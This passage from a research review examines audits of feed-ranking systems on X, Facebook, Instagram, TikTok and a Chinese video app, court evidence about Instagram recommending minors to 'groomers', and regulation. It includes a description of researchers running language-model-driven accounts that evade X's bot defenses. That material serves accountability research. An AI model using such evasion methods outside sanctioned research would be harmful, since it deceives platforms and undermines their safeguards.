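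Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly 20 tweets per person by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. The drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. Survey answers are therefore also an imperfect proxy, at least for an operator who wants users to encounter opposing views.

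These single snapshots show how concentrated attention was, but not lasting effects, since nobody's feed changed. When Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed the data with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants, Elon Musk's account appeared in the newest-first timelines of 94 of 376 people and in the ranked timelines of 179. The ranked timelines contained only about half as many different accounts as the newest-first ones.

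*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap after Twitter became X. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about values such as caring, tradition and security, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with those the ranking amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

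Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. If the system treats an angry reply as interest, it will show the person similar posts, and she may reply to those too. The researchers have not tested this loop experimentally, and only 149 participants supplied usable data on their own reactions.

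### Changing X's feed without X

In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's ranked feeds on X without the company's cooperation. The 1,256 participants used a browser extension, which they installed for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

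As Milli and colleagues note, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Facebook had a similar experience with the angry reaction, when a feared loss of engagement did not appear. But X earns money from time and advertising as well as from likes, and the test lasted only ten days. The experiment shows that this kind of content can affect feelings, but it does not measure the effect of X's ranking as a whole, because both groups started from a feed that X had already ranked.

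Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's whole ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and the Following feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

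Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first one. This allowed the researchers to measure separately what happens when the algorithm is switched on and when it is switched off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
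|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right-hand column are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political views, while switching it off moved them by 0.02. The group that could switch it off was three times as large, so an equal and opposite effect would have been easy to detect. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

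Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists than the newest-first feed, and it favored conservative posts. People new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. By the end of the study, their newest-first feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed such accounts long before, and turning the ranking off did not undo those choices.

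The explanation has weak points. Participants had chosen their original feeds, and those who prefer newest-first order may react differently to ranking for reasons the survey did not capture. That group had only about 1,200 participants. The effect also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Still, the result affects how to interpret the Facebook experiments, because their participants already used a ranked feed. Any effect that ranking had on them years earlier could have persisted after the experiments changed their feeds. The two sets of results are also less contradictory than they seem, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the change on the combined index in the X experiment was 0.12.

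A company that tests its ranking by turning it off for a sample of existing users could make the same mistake. Twitter's holdout group largely avoided it because its members had stayed on the newest-first timeline from the start.

The asymmetry also complicates audits that use a newest-first feed as their baseline. If ranking has already influenced whom a person follows, the baseline includes some of the ranking's effect, and the comparison will tend to understate that effect.

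### AI agents as test users

The artificial accounts in earlier audits of YouTube clicked according to fixed rules, so they imitated people poorly. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues instead let a language model choose what each account did. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28.

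The researchers first created 14 fictional people. Each had an age, gender, race, education and city drawn from census data, and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. OpenAI's GPT-4o model used a written description of each person to control 80 accounts, which began by choosing whom to follow from X's suggestions. Eight times a day, an account opened one of the two feeds for about ten minutes. The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and software carried out the choice in a web browser.

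The researchers then compared the share of each kind of post in the two feeds. For example, toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of For You, an amplification of 39%. The averages concealed large differences between accounts with left- and right-leaning descriptions:

| Kind of post | Amplification for left-leaning accounts | Amplification for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
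| Toxic | +80% | −4% |
| Polarizing | +37% | +26% |
| Political | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −1% | −17% |
| From authors with many followers | −11% | +38% |

The −4% and −1% are too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking showed both groups more right-leaning posts, so it was not simply matching each group's views. It also showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts.

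The result for toxic posts fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that the ranking suits Democrats less well, but not neatly with their explanation. The AI agents could not write replies, so the system cannot have learned to show them toxic posts from their own angry replies. Opening a post's replies may have had a similar effect, or the system may have used the number of replies the post drew from other users.

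The 80 accounts with the same description followed the same instructions, so Morosini and colleagues could also test the effect of changing the information X had about them. They gave some accounts a different age, a name associated with another gender, or an internet address in another place. On average, these changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But when the researchers compared accounts for each fictional person separately, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Some of these differences went in opposite directions, and an audit that only averaged over all users would have missed them.

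The agents cannot fully imitate human users. People may pause on posts they would never like, and ranking systems can learn from those pauses, but an agent's pause lasts only as long as the model takes to respond. The researchers also told the agents to react to at least one post in five, to give the system something to learn from, though many people react to far fewer. All the accounts were new, so X did not have years of history on them and may have relied more on their profiles.

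Most importantly for the question of preference shift, an agent's description never changes. A person who sees angry posts for a month may become angrier, but an agent keeps reacting according to its instructions. This allows a clean comparison between accounts, but it makes it impossible to measure any effect on the user.

### An intervention that changed the system

The experiments on X studied how ranking affects people. The bedtime campaign on a Chinese short-video platform illustrates how an intervention can also affect the ranking. The campaign boosted at most one celebrity video per person, while a typical user receives about 400 videos a day. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the group eligible for the boost, according to Luo and colleagues. Livestream viewing, which the boost could not directly affect, did not change. Neither did overall use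 among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations also rose by 3.9% for gaming videos and 2.5% for anime, while it fell by 2.4% for books and 1.3% for current affairs. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained most were generally popular with celebrity fans before the campaign, which suggests that the system had updated its profiles of these users.

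But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%. If the system had discovered an unmet demand for celebrities, that category would probably have gained more than gaming. People who stay up later may also watch different things, so the change in their hours could have altered the mix. It is therefore much easier to show that the campaign raised late-night use than to show how, and the mechanism remains uncertain even though the platform had the logs, assigned users at random and controlled the boost.

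The same complication may affect experiments by outsiders. When an extension moves hostile posts down the feed, the user's reactions to the new order still go to X, whose system can learn from them. Over ten days this may not matter much, but in a longer test the researchers could be measuring a feed that had adapted to their intervention.

### Reconstructing the ranking of misinformation

Experiments on a complete feed cannot easily identify which part of the ranking is responsible for an effect. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) tried to isolate the parts by rebuilding X's ranking from the code it released in 2023 and running it on posts from the 2024 election. Because this was a simulation, their results are evidence about how such a formula behaves, not a measurement of what X's users saw.

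They focus on the step that adds up predicted reactions. In their account of the 2023 code, a reply counts for 13.5 points, a retweet for 1 and a like for 0.5. (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had reported 27 for a reply.) Suppose a post has a 40% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. It scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.31. Another post, with chances of 10%, 2% and 1.5% for the same reactions, scores 0.27. The first post ranks higher although almost nobody is likely to reply, because likes and retweets can make up for missing replies.

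In Li and Gao's data, this helped posts linking to unreliable sites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the reactions to unreliable sources and 46% of the reactions to reliable ones. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage and sometimes increased it. Setting a minimum worked better, with the system lowering a post's score unless it predicted enough replies or quotations. If it halved the score of any post with less than a 0.5% predicted chance of a reply, the first post above would fall to 0.16 and rank below the second. In the simulation, such a rule moved views away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement.

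Li and Gao assume that writing a reply takes thought. Facebook assumed something similar in 2018 when it gave long comments 30 points, and it ended up rewarding arguments. Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies matched their stated values less well than their likes did. A rule that requires replies could therefore reduce misinformation but increase hostility, and a simulation that tracks only the reliability of sources would not show the increase in hostility.

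X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Nothing links the change to any of these studies. Outsiders can put the new number into a simulation, but they would need a new audit of live feeds to learn what the change did.

### What a null result leaves open

A study that finds no change in users' opinions does not show that the feed behaves as its operator intends. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, the two feeds differed by about 40% in their share of untrustworthy content, and attitudes did not measurably change. A ranking fault of the same size would probably not have shown up in an opinion survey either. When Facebook's downranking failed in 2021, the company noticed because it was counting views of the posts it meant to suppress.

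Many harms also have little to do with political opinions. For example, YouTube's recommendations of home videos put children at risk, and a skewed job ad can deprive someone of an opportunity. Like Twitter's holdout, the experiments also miss any effect that ranking has on what politicians, publishers and other users post.

The null results are evidence against the strong claim that a few months of ordinary ranking on Facebook made the average user much more hostile or extreme. An operator cannot use them to judge whether its system is working properly, because the researchers measured users' attitudes, and the fault may be in what the system selects.

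### Who controls access

Researchers get the most complete view by working with the platform. In the 2020 experiments, they had records of what people saw on Facebook and Instagram and could change the ranking for randomly chosen users. But Meta decided that the project would go ahead, ran it on its own servers, and could change the ranking while it was under way. A technical fault weakened the echo-chamber experiment on November 2 and 3, as Americans were voting. Nyhan and colleagues saw it in their daily data and reported it.

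Users can also donate data by sharing their account names or letting a browser extension copy their feeds. Donated data shows what real people saw, including the effects of years of personal history. It covers only people who agree to share it, and they may differ from other users. In the experiment on X's two feeds, 599 of the 4,965 participants ran the extension at the end. An extension can also reorder a feed, as in Piccardi's experiment, but only in the browser where it is installed and only with posts the platform has already sent.

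With artificial accounts, researchers can do without volunteers and test kinds of users they could not recruit. But the platform has to tolerate the accounts, or the researchers have to get around its defenses. Morosini and colleagues added pauses so that the accounts would look human, gave each one an internet address in the right place, and built software to recover accounts that X had locked. They also consulted a law clinic, because the audit relied on a 2018 American court decision about research that violates a site's terms of service.

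Companies have ended some of the access that outside researchers relied on. Efstratiou and colleagues note that YouTube no longer offers the data connection that made many earlier audits possible. Bagchi and colleagues report that X and Reddit became less transparent and that, as of 2024, Meta had not updated its dataset of news links since 2022. X has released its ranking code, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify it without the trained model and the data it runs on.

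The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and their plans for protecting the data before it sends the company a formal request. Applications for internal data opened in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

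Bagchi and colleagues thought the law could make independent audits possible if regulators enforced it properly. In principle, researchers could use it to request the results of tests a company has already run, which would help them work out when a ranking changed or check the company's account of the change. But this right to data does not oblige a platform to show a random group of users a different feed, so an experiment like those of 2020 still requires the company's consent.

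## What court documents showed about Instagram and TikTok, 2023 to 2026

Lawsuits in the United States have given outsiders another way to learn what platforms know. During discovery, a stage before trial, each side can make the other hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. From 2023 to 2026, suits by New Mexico, dozens of other states, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and hundreds of families and school districts put internal studies, emails and chats from Meta and TikTok on the public record.

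### How Instagram recommended minors to "groomers"

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal and researchers at Stanford University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that Instagram's recommendations helped buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material find each other. New Mexico sued Meta that December. The state alleged that Meta's recommendations steered children's accounts toward predatory adults and networks trading in exploitative content (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026).

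Meta's staff had found a related problem more than four years before the lawsuit. Their report, "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram", circulated among executives in June 2019. The public learned of it in May 2025, when the FTC presented it at an antitrust trial over Meta's purchase of Instagram. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) explains that Meta used "groomers" for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way toward children. The people behind these accounts had not necessarily broken a rule that would get them banned.

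The staff compared Instagram's follow suggestions for these accounts with those for all adults. Minors made up 27% of the suggestions to groomers and 7% of those to adults in general. Racket News' *Matching Teens to "Groomers" Was Once Part of This Company's Business* quotes the slide with these figures. According to the slide, Instagram had also recommended nearly 2 million minors to groomers in three months, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. If each minor was recommended at least once, groomers sent more than 400,000 requests. The comparison with all adults makes this stronger evidence than Facebook's 2016 figure on extremist groups, which had no such baseline.

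*Measuring Risk*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), cites a plaintiffs' brief for the claim that in 2023 Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors. The number of minors, the three-month period and the 22% all match the 2019 slide, so this is almost certainly the same finding with the wrong year and the direction reversed. On the slide, the adults received the suggestions and sent the requests. The brief is also the source for a 2022 audit in which Instagram reportedly recommended 1.4 million suspicious adults to minors in a single day, so that figure should be treated with some caution too.

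A recommender can produce this pattern without any information about who is dangerous. Suppose it suggests accounts linked to those a person already follows. Suppose also that, because teenagers mostly follow other teenagers, minors hold 60% of the accounts linked to a typical teenager's account, compared with 5% of those linked to a typical adult's. If 4% of the accounts an adult follows belong to teenagers, minors will make up 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 5%, or about 7%, of his suggestions. If 40% do, the share rises to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%.

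Those percentages are invented to reproduce Meta's two figures, but they also show how the pattern can grow. Suppose the second man follows 100 accounts, then adds 20 of the teenagers the system suggests and none of the adults. Half of the accounts he follows would then belong to teenagers, and the share of minors in his next suggestions would rise to 32.5%. Meta has not published an explanation, so this mechanism is inferred, as it was for YouTube's recommendations of home videos.

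Meta's staff found the pattern by labeling suspicious accounts and then checking what the system had suggested to those accounts. Counting new connections would not have revealed the problem, because a suggestion that leads to a follow request is a success by that measure.

Nobody has established when the problem began. In May 2018 Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against harmful content, wrote to Adam Mosseri, then a senior product executive and later the head of Instagram, that grooming "really worries me". Meta says it began work that year to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021 it introduced technology that looks for signs such as a teenager blocking an adult, and it says these adults and teenagers no longer appear in each other's recommendations. When the FTC showed the report in court, a Meta spokesperson dismissed "out-of-context and years-old documents".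 Meta also told Racket News that the study was one piece of work that the company had since expanded significantly.

### What the companies could count and what they could explain

Chapman and Steinberg compared what Meta and TikTok tell European regulators with internal documents from the American cases. They found that both companies measured risks to young users in great detail. One Instagram presentation defined five signs of problematic use between midnight and 4 a.m., such as many sessions shorter than 15 seconds, or reopening the app within ten minutes without interacting. About 1.5 million American teenagers, or 11.7% of those on Instagram, showed at least one sign. A third of teenagers' sessions in those hours began with a notification.

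TikTok staff calculated that the 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds who used the app most spent more than four hours a day on it, and they labeled six hours or more "objective harmful usage". An internal strategy document described compulsive use as "rampant".

Many of these figures came from experts hired by the plaintiffs, often without a date or a clear indication of which users were counted. Some of the figures cannot describe the same group of people. According to one expert, nearly 9 million American minors used TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day. Another expert counted 10 million users above six hours, whom Chapman and Steinberg presume to be American minors. Anyone above six hours is also above 3.5, so the second count could be larger only if it covered a wider population.

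Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, testified in February 2026 that even the company's experts do not understand how its algorithms work. He left in 2020, so he had no inside knowledge of Meta's current systems. But his testimony fits the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, in which Facebook employees described their ranking as too complex to understand.

Boland and the Knight-Georgetown reports can both be right, because a company can measure what a system does without knowing why it does it. Meta's staff had to label accounts and count suggestions to produce the 27% figure, but they could do this without understanding the model. To explain why the model suggested a particular girl to a particular man, they would have had to trace the contribution of every signal it used.

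Meta could block suggestions between suspicious adults and minors without knowing why the model made them, because engineers can add a rule that runs after the model. But such a rule requires knowing who is suspicious and who is a minor, and Meta's measurements of both were weak. It could also count victims much less reliably than minutes of use. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes a 2018 internal report that a witness for the state read aloud. According to the report, Instagram did not collect users' ages, and most sexualized conversation took place in private messages, which the company seldom reviewed.

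The second Knight-Georgetown report, *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), cites internal communications suggesting that YouTube had never evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use, although it had the data and analysts to do so.

### Findings that did not reach decision-makers

A safety finding is of little use for oversight unless it reaches someone who can act on it. In a 2023 chat, Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting safety findings meant for Mosseri, who runs Instagram. If they were right, he could read a safety study without learning everything it had found. Lawyers have reason to be cautious because a frank internal study can become a court exhibit, as the 2019 report did. The lawsuits that revealed these findings may therefore have given companies a reason to record fewer of them.

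Two former Meta researchers made a more serious accusation about the company's virtual reality products, claiming that Meta had erased data on child grooming. Meta disputed this. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company's response was "dishonest, at best". His former colleague Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, rejected Meta's statement that the accusation rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Meta also said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. The dispute is largely the researchers' word against the company's, and erased data would be hard for either side to produce.

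TikTok's limit on its safety tools also affected what the company could learn. When its staff developed screen-time tools, executives agreed to accept a drop of up to 5% in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app. Product teams then ran A/B tests to check that the tools stayed within the limit. Companies often set such limits, called guardrail metrics, to catch accidental damage from a new feature, but these tools were meant to reduce time on the app.

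For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on TikTok, a 5% cut is 12 minutes, which leaves almost four hours. Commenting on the tests, an employee said less time on the app could also mean "revenue loss".

Suppose a team builds three versions of a tool, which reduce use by 3%, 5% and 25%. The rule would eliminate the third, although it works best. A team that knows the rule in advance has little reason to build the third version, so the company may never learn whether a strong tool is possible.

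It is less clear how strictly TikTok enforced the limit. One expert reported that the tools reduced minors' weekday use by about ten minutes. That is almost 10% of the 1.74 hours a day that users TikTok predicted to be under 15 spent on average, according to its data. Either the ten-minute reduction was measured among heavier users, or TikTok relaxed the limit. Chapman and Steinberg say only that the company "initially" required it.

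According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta made a comparable allowance in its ranking, letting a change to its algorithms worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. If 100 successive changes each used the full allowance, the safety measure would worsen by about 27% for teenagers and 10.5% for users in general.

The plaintiffs treat the higher figure as evidence that Meta cared less about teenagers' safety, but it could have a statistical reason. Smaller groups give wider margins of error, and a group one-sixth the size would have a margin about 2.4 times as wide. If teenagers make up roughly a sixth of users, the two limits may reflect the smallest effects the company's tests could detect. Even so, Meta would be accepting larger undetected losses for teenagers, who, according to an internal presentation, already saw more than twice as much bullying, self-harm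 and violent content as the average user.

### What the EU's risk assessments left out

The Digital Services Act, the same European law that gives researchers a right to some data, requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and take effective measures against them. They published their latest assessments in November 2025. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta and TikTok described many safety measures but gave little evidence that any of them worked. The companies' internal records often covered the same subjects:

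| Subject | EU risk assessment, 2025 | Internal data from US lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's suggested accounts | Could "connect bad actors to minors"; special tools identify suspicious accounts | In 2019, minors made up 27% of suggestions to "groomers" and 7% of suggestions to all adults |
| Instagram's parental supervision | Described without an adoption rate | 0.38% of young US users enrolled in March 2025 |
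| Instagram's notifications | No focus on any link to extended use | A third of teenagers' sessions from midnight to 4 a.m. began with one |
| TikTok's screen-time tools | Help users manage their time | About 1.5% of users had turned on breaks, and at most 1.8% had turned on sleep reminders |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because most of the internal data concern American users and some are years older than the assessments. The 2019 figure, for example, predates the restrictions Meta introduced in 2021. But the internal data show what kind of evidence the companies could have provided.

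The statistics in the public assessments are difficult to interpret. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords, but not whether the filters worked. Meta reported that Facebook removed 4.6 million items for child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025, and that the company itself had detected almost 96% of them. That percentage covers only what Facebook removed. If Facebook removed 50 out of 100 such items and had detected 48 of those 50 itself, the rate would be 96% even though half the material remained.

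Meta's assessments also list controls that let people adjust their own recommendations, such as Instagram's "Not Interested" feature for marking content they do not want to see. From November 2023 to April 2024, 0.029% of users, or about one in 3,400, used it. TikTok's records suggest that default settings strongly affect how many people have a tool turned on. After the company turned on daily limit reminders for everyone in 2023, between 77% and 91% of users had them, while use of tools that people had to find themselves stayed below 2%. Having a reminder does not mean that a person used the app less, but tools with so few users can have little overall effect.

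In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law and that its risk assessment and countermeasures were inadequate. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The following month, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Snap over its protection of children.

### The verdicts and the settlement with the states

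Two American juries reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. They decided the designs were a substantial factor in harming a young woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

In New Mexico, the jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. In a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which brought the total to $942 million. He also ordered five years of supervised changes, including time limits for minors, no overnight notifications and public reports to the court twice a year. The state's summary lists stronger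 safeguards against exploitation but no requirement to test the recommender.

These are decisions by trial courts, and higher courts may disagree about how far they can go. The federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and companies argue that it also covers how they arrange those posts. The judge in New Mexico rejected Meta's reliance on it. By contrast, the federal judge in a case brought by 29 states limited their claims about harmful design to appearance-altering features, tools for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's multiple accounts, which left out the ranking itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts those limits.

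The federal trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general in the settlement, from every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas, plus the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The minimum is $12.1 billion, according to New Jersey's attorney general, as cited by CyberInsider. The agreement required court approval.

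Most of its terms concern when and how long teenagers use the apps. Unless a parent lifts the restrictions, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The terms on ranking require Meta to offer these users a feed without personalization and to keep reviewing and improving its existing measures on harmful content. The announcement does not mention any duty to change what the ranking optimizes, keep a holdout group, or publish A/B test results.

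The independent auditor could do more for oversight than any other provision. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the auditor will spend five years evaluating whether Meta carries out the terms and whether they work. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor can examine relevant data, systems and records, and question staff, then report to a committee of attorneys general. The public will get summaries. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, IAPP reports.

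The auditor can see only "nonprivileged" material. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when they concern legal advice. If lawyers edit safety research, as the Instagram employees complained, Meta might argue that some of the unedited findings are privileged. The auditor also serves for only five years, while most of the obligations last ten.

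### Did the companies simply choose not to act?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these cases were not failures of oversight, because executives knew what their systems were doing and left them alone. If so, better monitoring would only have given the same people more reports to set aside.

According to a planning document for the first half of 2019, Instagram's safety team would do no "major proactive work" on several problems, including some forms of child exploitation. That February, Rosen wrote that the shortage of resources "was deliberate", because Mark Zuckerberg thought Instagram had another year or two to catch up with Facebook. Fortune (2024) reported that in a 2020 chat from the New Mexico case, an employee described child safety as "an explicit non-goal this half". *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) describes emails from the same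 year in which executives debated safety measures that could reduce teenagers' engagement, while Instagram was recording 500,000 victims of inappropriate interactions a day.

The evidence on compulsive use is also strong. Zuckerberg answered "Yes" under oath when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Before launching an optional break reminder, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it, and only 0.4% turned it on. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profits first and pointed out that it earns nothing from people while they are off its apps, according to Fortune (2026).

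Meta argued that it had been aware of problems among teenagers and had taken many steps to address them, Michigan Public (2026) noted. Its lawyers also argued that social media addiction is not a recognized diagnosis and that the science was uncertain, so its public denials were neither false nor knowingly false. The judge left those questions for trial. Mosseri testified that there were "no silver bullets" and objected to the emphasis on how few people used the break reminder, Fortune (2026) reported. A spokesperson had earlier said that the plaintiffs' filings relied on "cherry-picked quotes", according to KOAA.

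The objection fits TikTok's screen-time rule best. The company set a goal, measured its progress and adjusted its tools to stay within the limit. By Chin and colleagues' definition, it was in control, but it was pursuing a goal that conflicted with the one it described to the public.

The description "chose not to act" fits Instagram's account recommendations less well. Executives had reason to worry about grooming before June 2019, but no public document shows they knew then that the system was recommending minors to groomers at almost four times the usual rate. They did know after the June 2019 report. Meta's 2021 technology came about two years later, so the company acted slowly on a danger to children, but the description is too strong for the whole period.

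The 2019 plan also shows that a company's own choices can keep it ignorant of a harm. A team that does no proactive work on a problem learns about it mainly from complaints, and many children who are being groomed do not complain. Rosen denied under cross-examination that Meta had deprived Instagram's safety team of resources. But if the company understaffed the team that would have measured the harm, its executives were responsible for what they did not know, and they would still have learned something new from better monitoring.

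In a 2023 email, Kevin Martin, a senior policy executive at Meta, listed the company's limits on contact between adults and minors and then wrote that it had never enforced them, according to the state's witness in New Mexico. This email is harder to classify because it is unclear from the witness's account whether other executives mistakenly believed the limits were in force or knowingly left children without that protection.

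The choice of documents also favors the objection. The states had to prove that Meta misled the public, so their lawyers looked for evidence of what its executives knew. If nobody at the company had measured a harm, the lawyers would have found little about it, and it would probably be missing from the court record.

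## Failures in newer feeds and in chatbots trained on user feedback, 2025 to 2026

On July 13, 2026, X disclosed a failure that its staff had apparently just noticed. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced "a small tweak" that would make people's posts more visible to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. He wrote that information about mutuals had been missing from the ranking, which "made your friends appear less in your replies", and that the replies came to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quotes the announcement and comments that a feed should always have taken account of whom people choose to follow.

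Users noticed a problem before X did, and many complained, according to 9to5Mac, that their feeds no longer consisted of people they followed and that strangers filled their replies. Such complaints don't show that an input is missing, and Bier did not explain in the announcement how X's staff found the missing input.

His wording allows two interpretations. In *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Engadget took him to mean that X had failed to display friends' replies prominently. But Bier also wrote of showing posts to friends, so he may have meant that friends never saw the posts and couldn't reply. If strangers came to dominate the replies that way, the fault could have reinforced itself. X's ranking model uses up to 128 posts that a person recently reacted to. When a friend's posts stop appearing, the person stops reacting to them, and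 the friend drops out of that record. The model then has less basis for showing the person that friend's next post.

### When the data went missing

The Verge, quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)*, pointed out that Bier did not explain how the data had gone missing. Nobody has published a date either.

The most obvious possible cause is X's move to a single large ranking model. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. X (2026) says in the notes to its May 2026 code release that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" in favor of a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. A hand-engineered feature is an input defined by a person, such as whether two accounts follow each other. If X dropped that input with the rest in November,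 the data had been missing for about eight months.

However, no source links the two events, and the May code complicates the theory. Its notes list "mutual follow graphs" and "mutual follow scores" among the data the system fetches before ranking, so X was already collecting similar data two months before Bier's announcement.

The system may have fetched the mutual-follow scores without giving them to the ranking model. A walk-through of the code by nisalrenuja (2026), *X For You Feed Algorithm*, lists three inputs to that model: a representation of the user, the user's recent reactions and the candidate posts. Mutual follows are not among them. This is only suggestive, because X could have used the scores at another stage, and the public code may not match what was running in July.

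### What a single model hides

A ranking model could lack this information and still pass its checks. Suppose 20% of the posts a user sees come from friends and the rest from strangers. She replies to 6% of her friends' posts and 1% of the strangers'. A model that cannot tell friends from strangers predicts a 2% chance of a reply for every post, since 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Her reply rate in the log is also 2%, so the predictions look accurate. To find the error, an engineer would have to compare predictions with results for friends alone, which would require the data that the model lacks.

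Sculley and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2015. X's model can partly compensate because a user's history shows which authors she tends to reply to, but it learns least about the friends whose posts it seldom shows her.

When a ranking uses many separate signals, an engineer can set an alarm for any that goes blank, but a single model has fewer parts to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, called X's published code less transparent than it might seem. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he contrasts it with earlier versions, in which readers could find explicit references to Musk's posts and to the two American parties. If the new model learned from users' behavior to favor someone's posts, that preference would not appear in the code.

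The change also has advantages. X says that dropping the hand-made features makes its data systems much simpler, which should leave fewer places for ordinary software faults. And people may not understand a ranking even when the system has many separate parts, as Facebook's employees had found.

People at X still choose the weights for the model's predictions and can change those weights while the system is running. The May release had 22 predictions but did not include the weights' values.

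### Evidence on the repair and X's later changes

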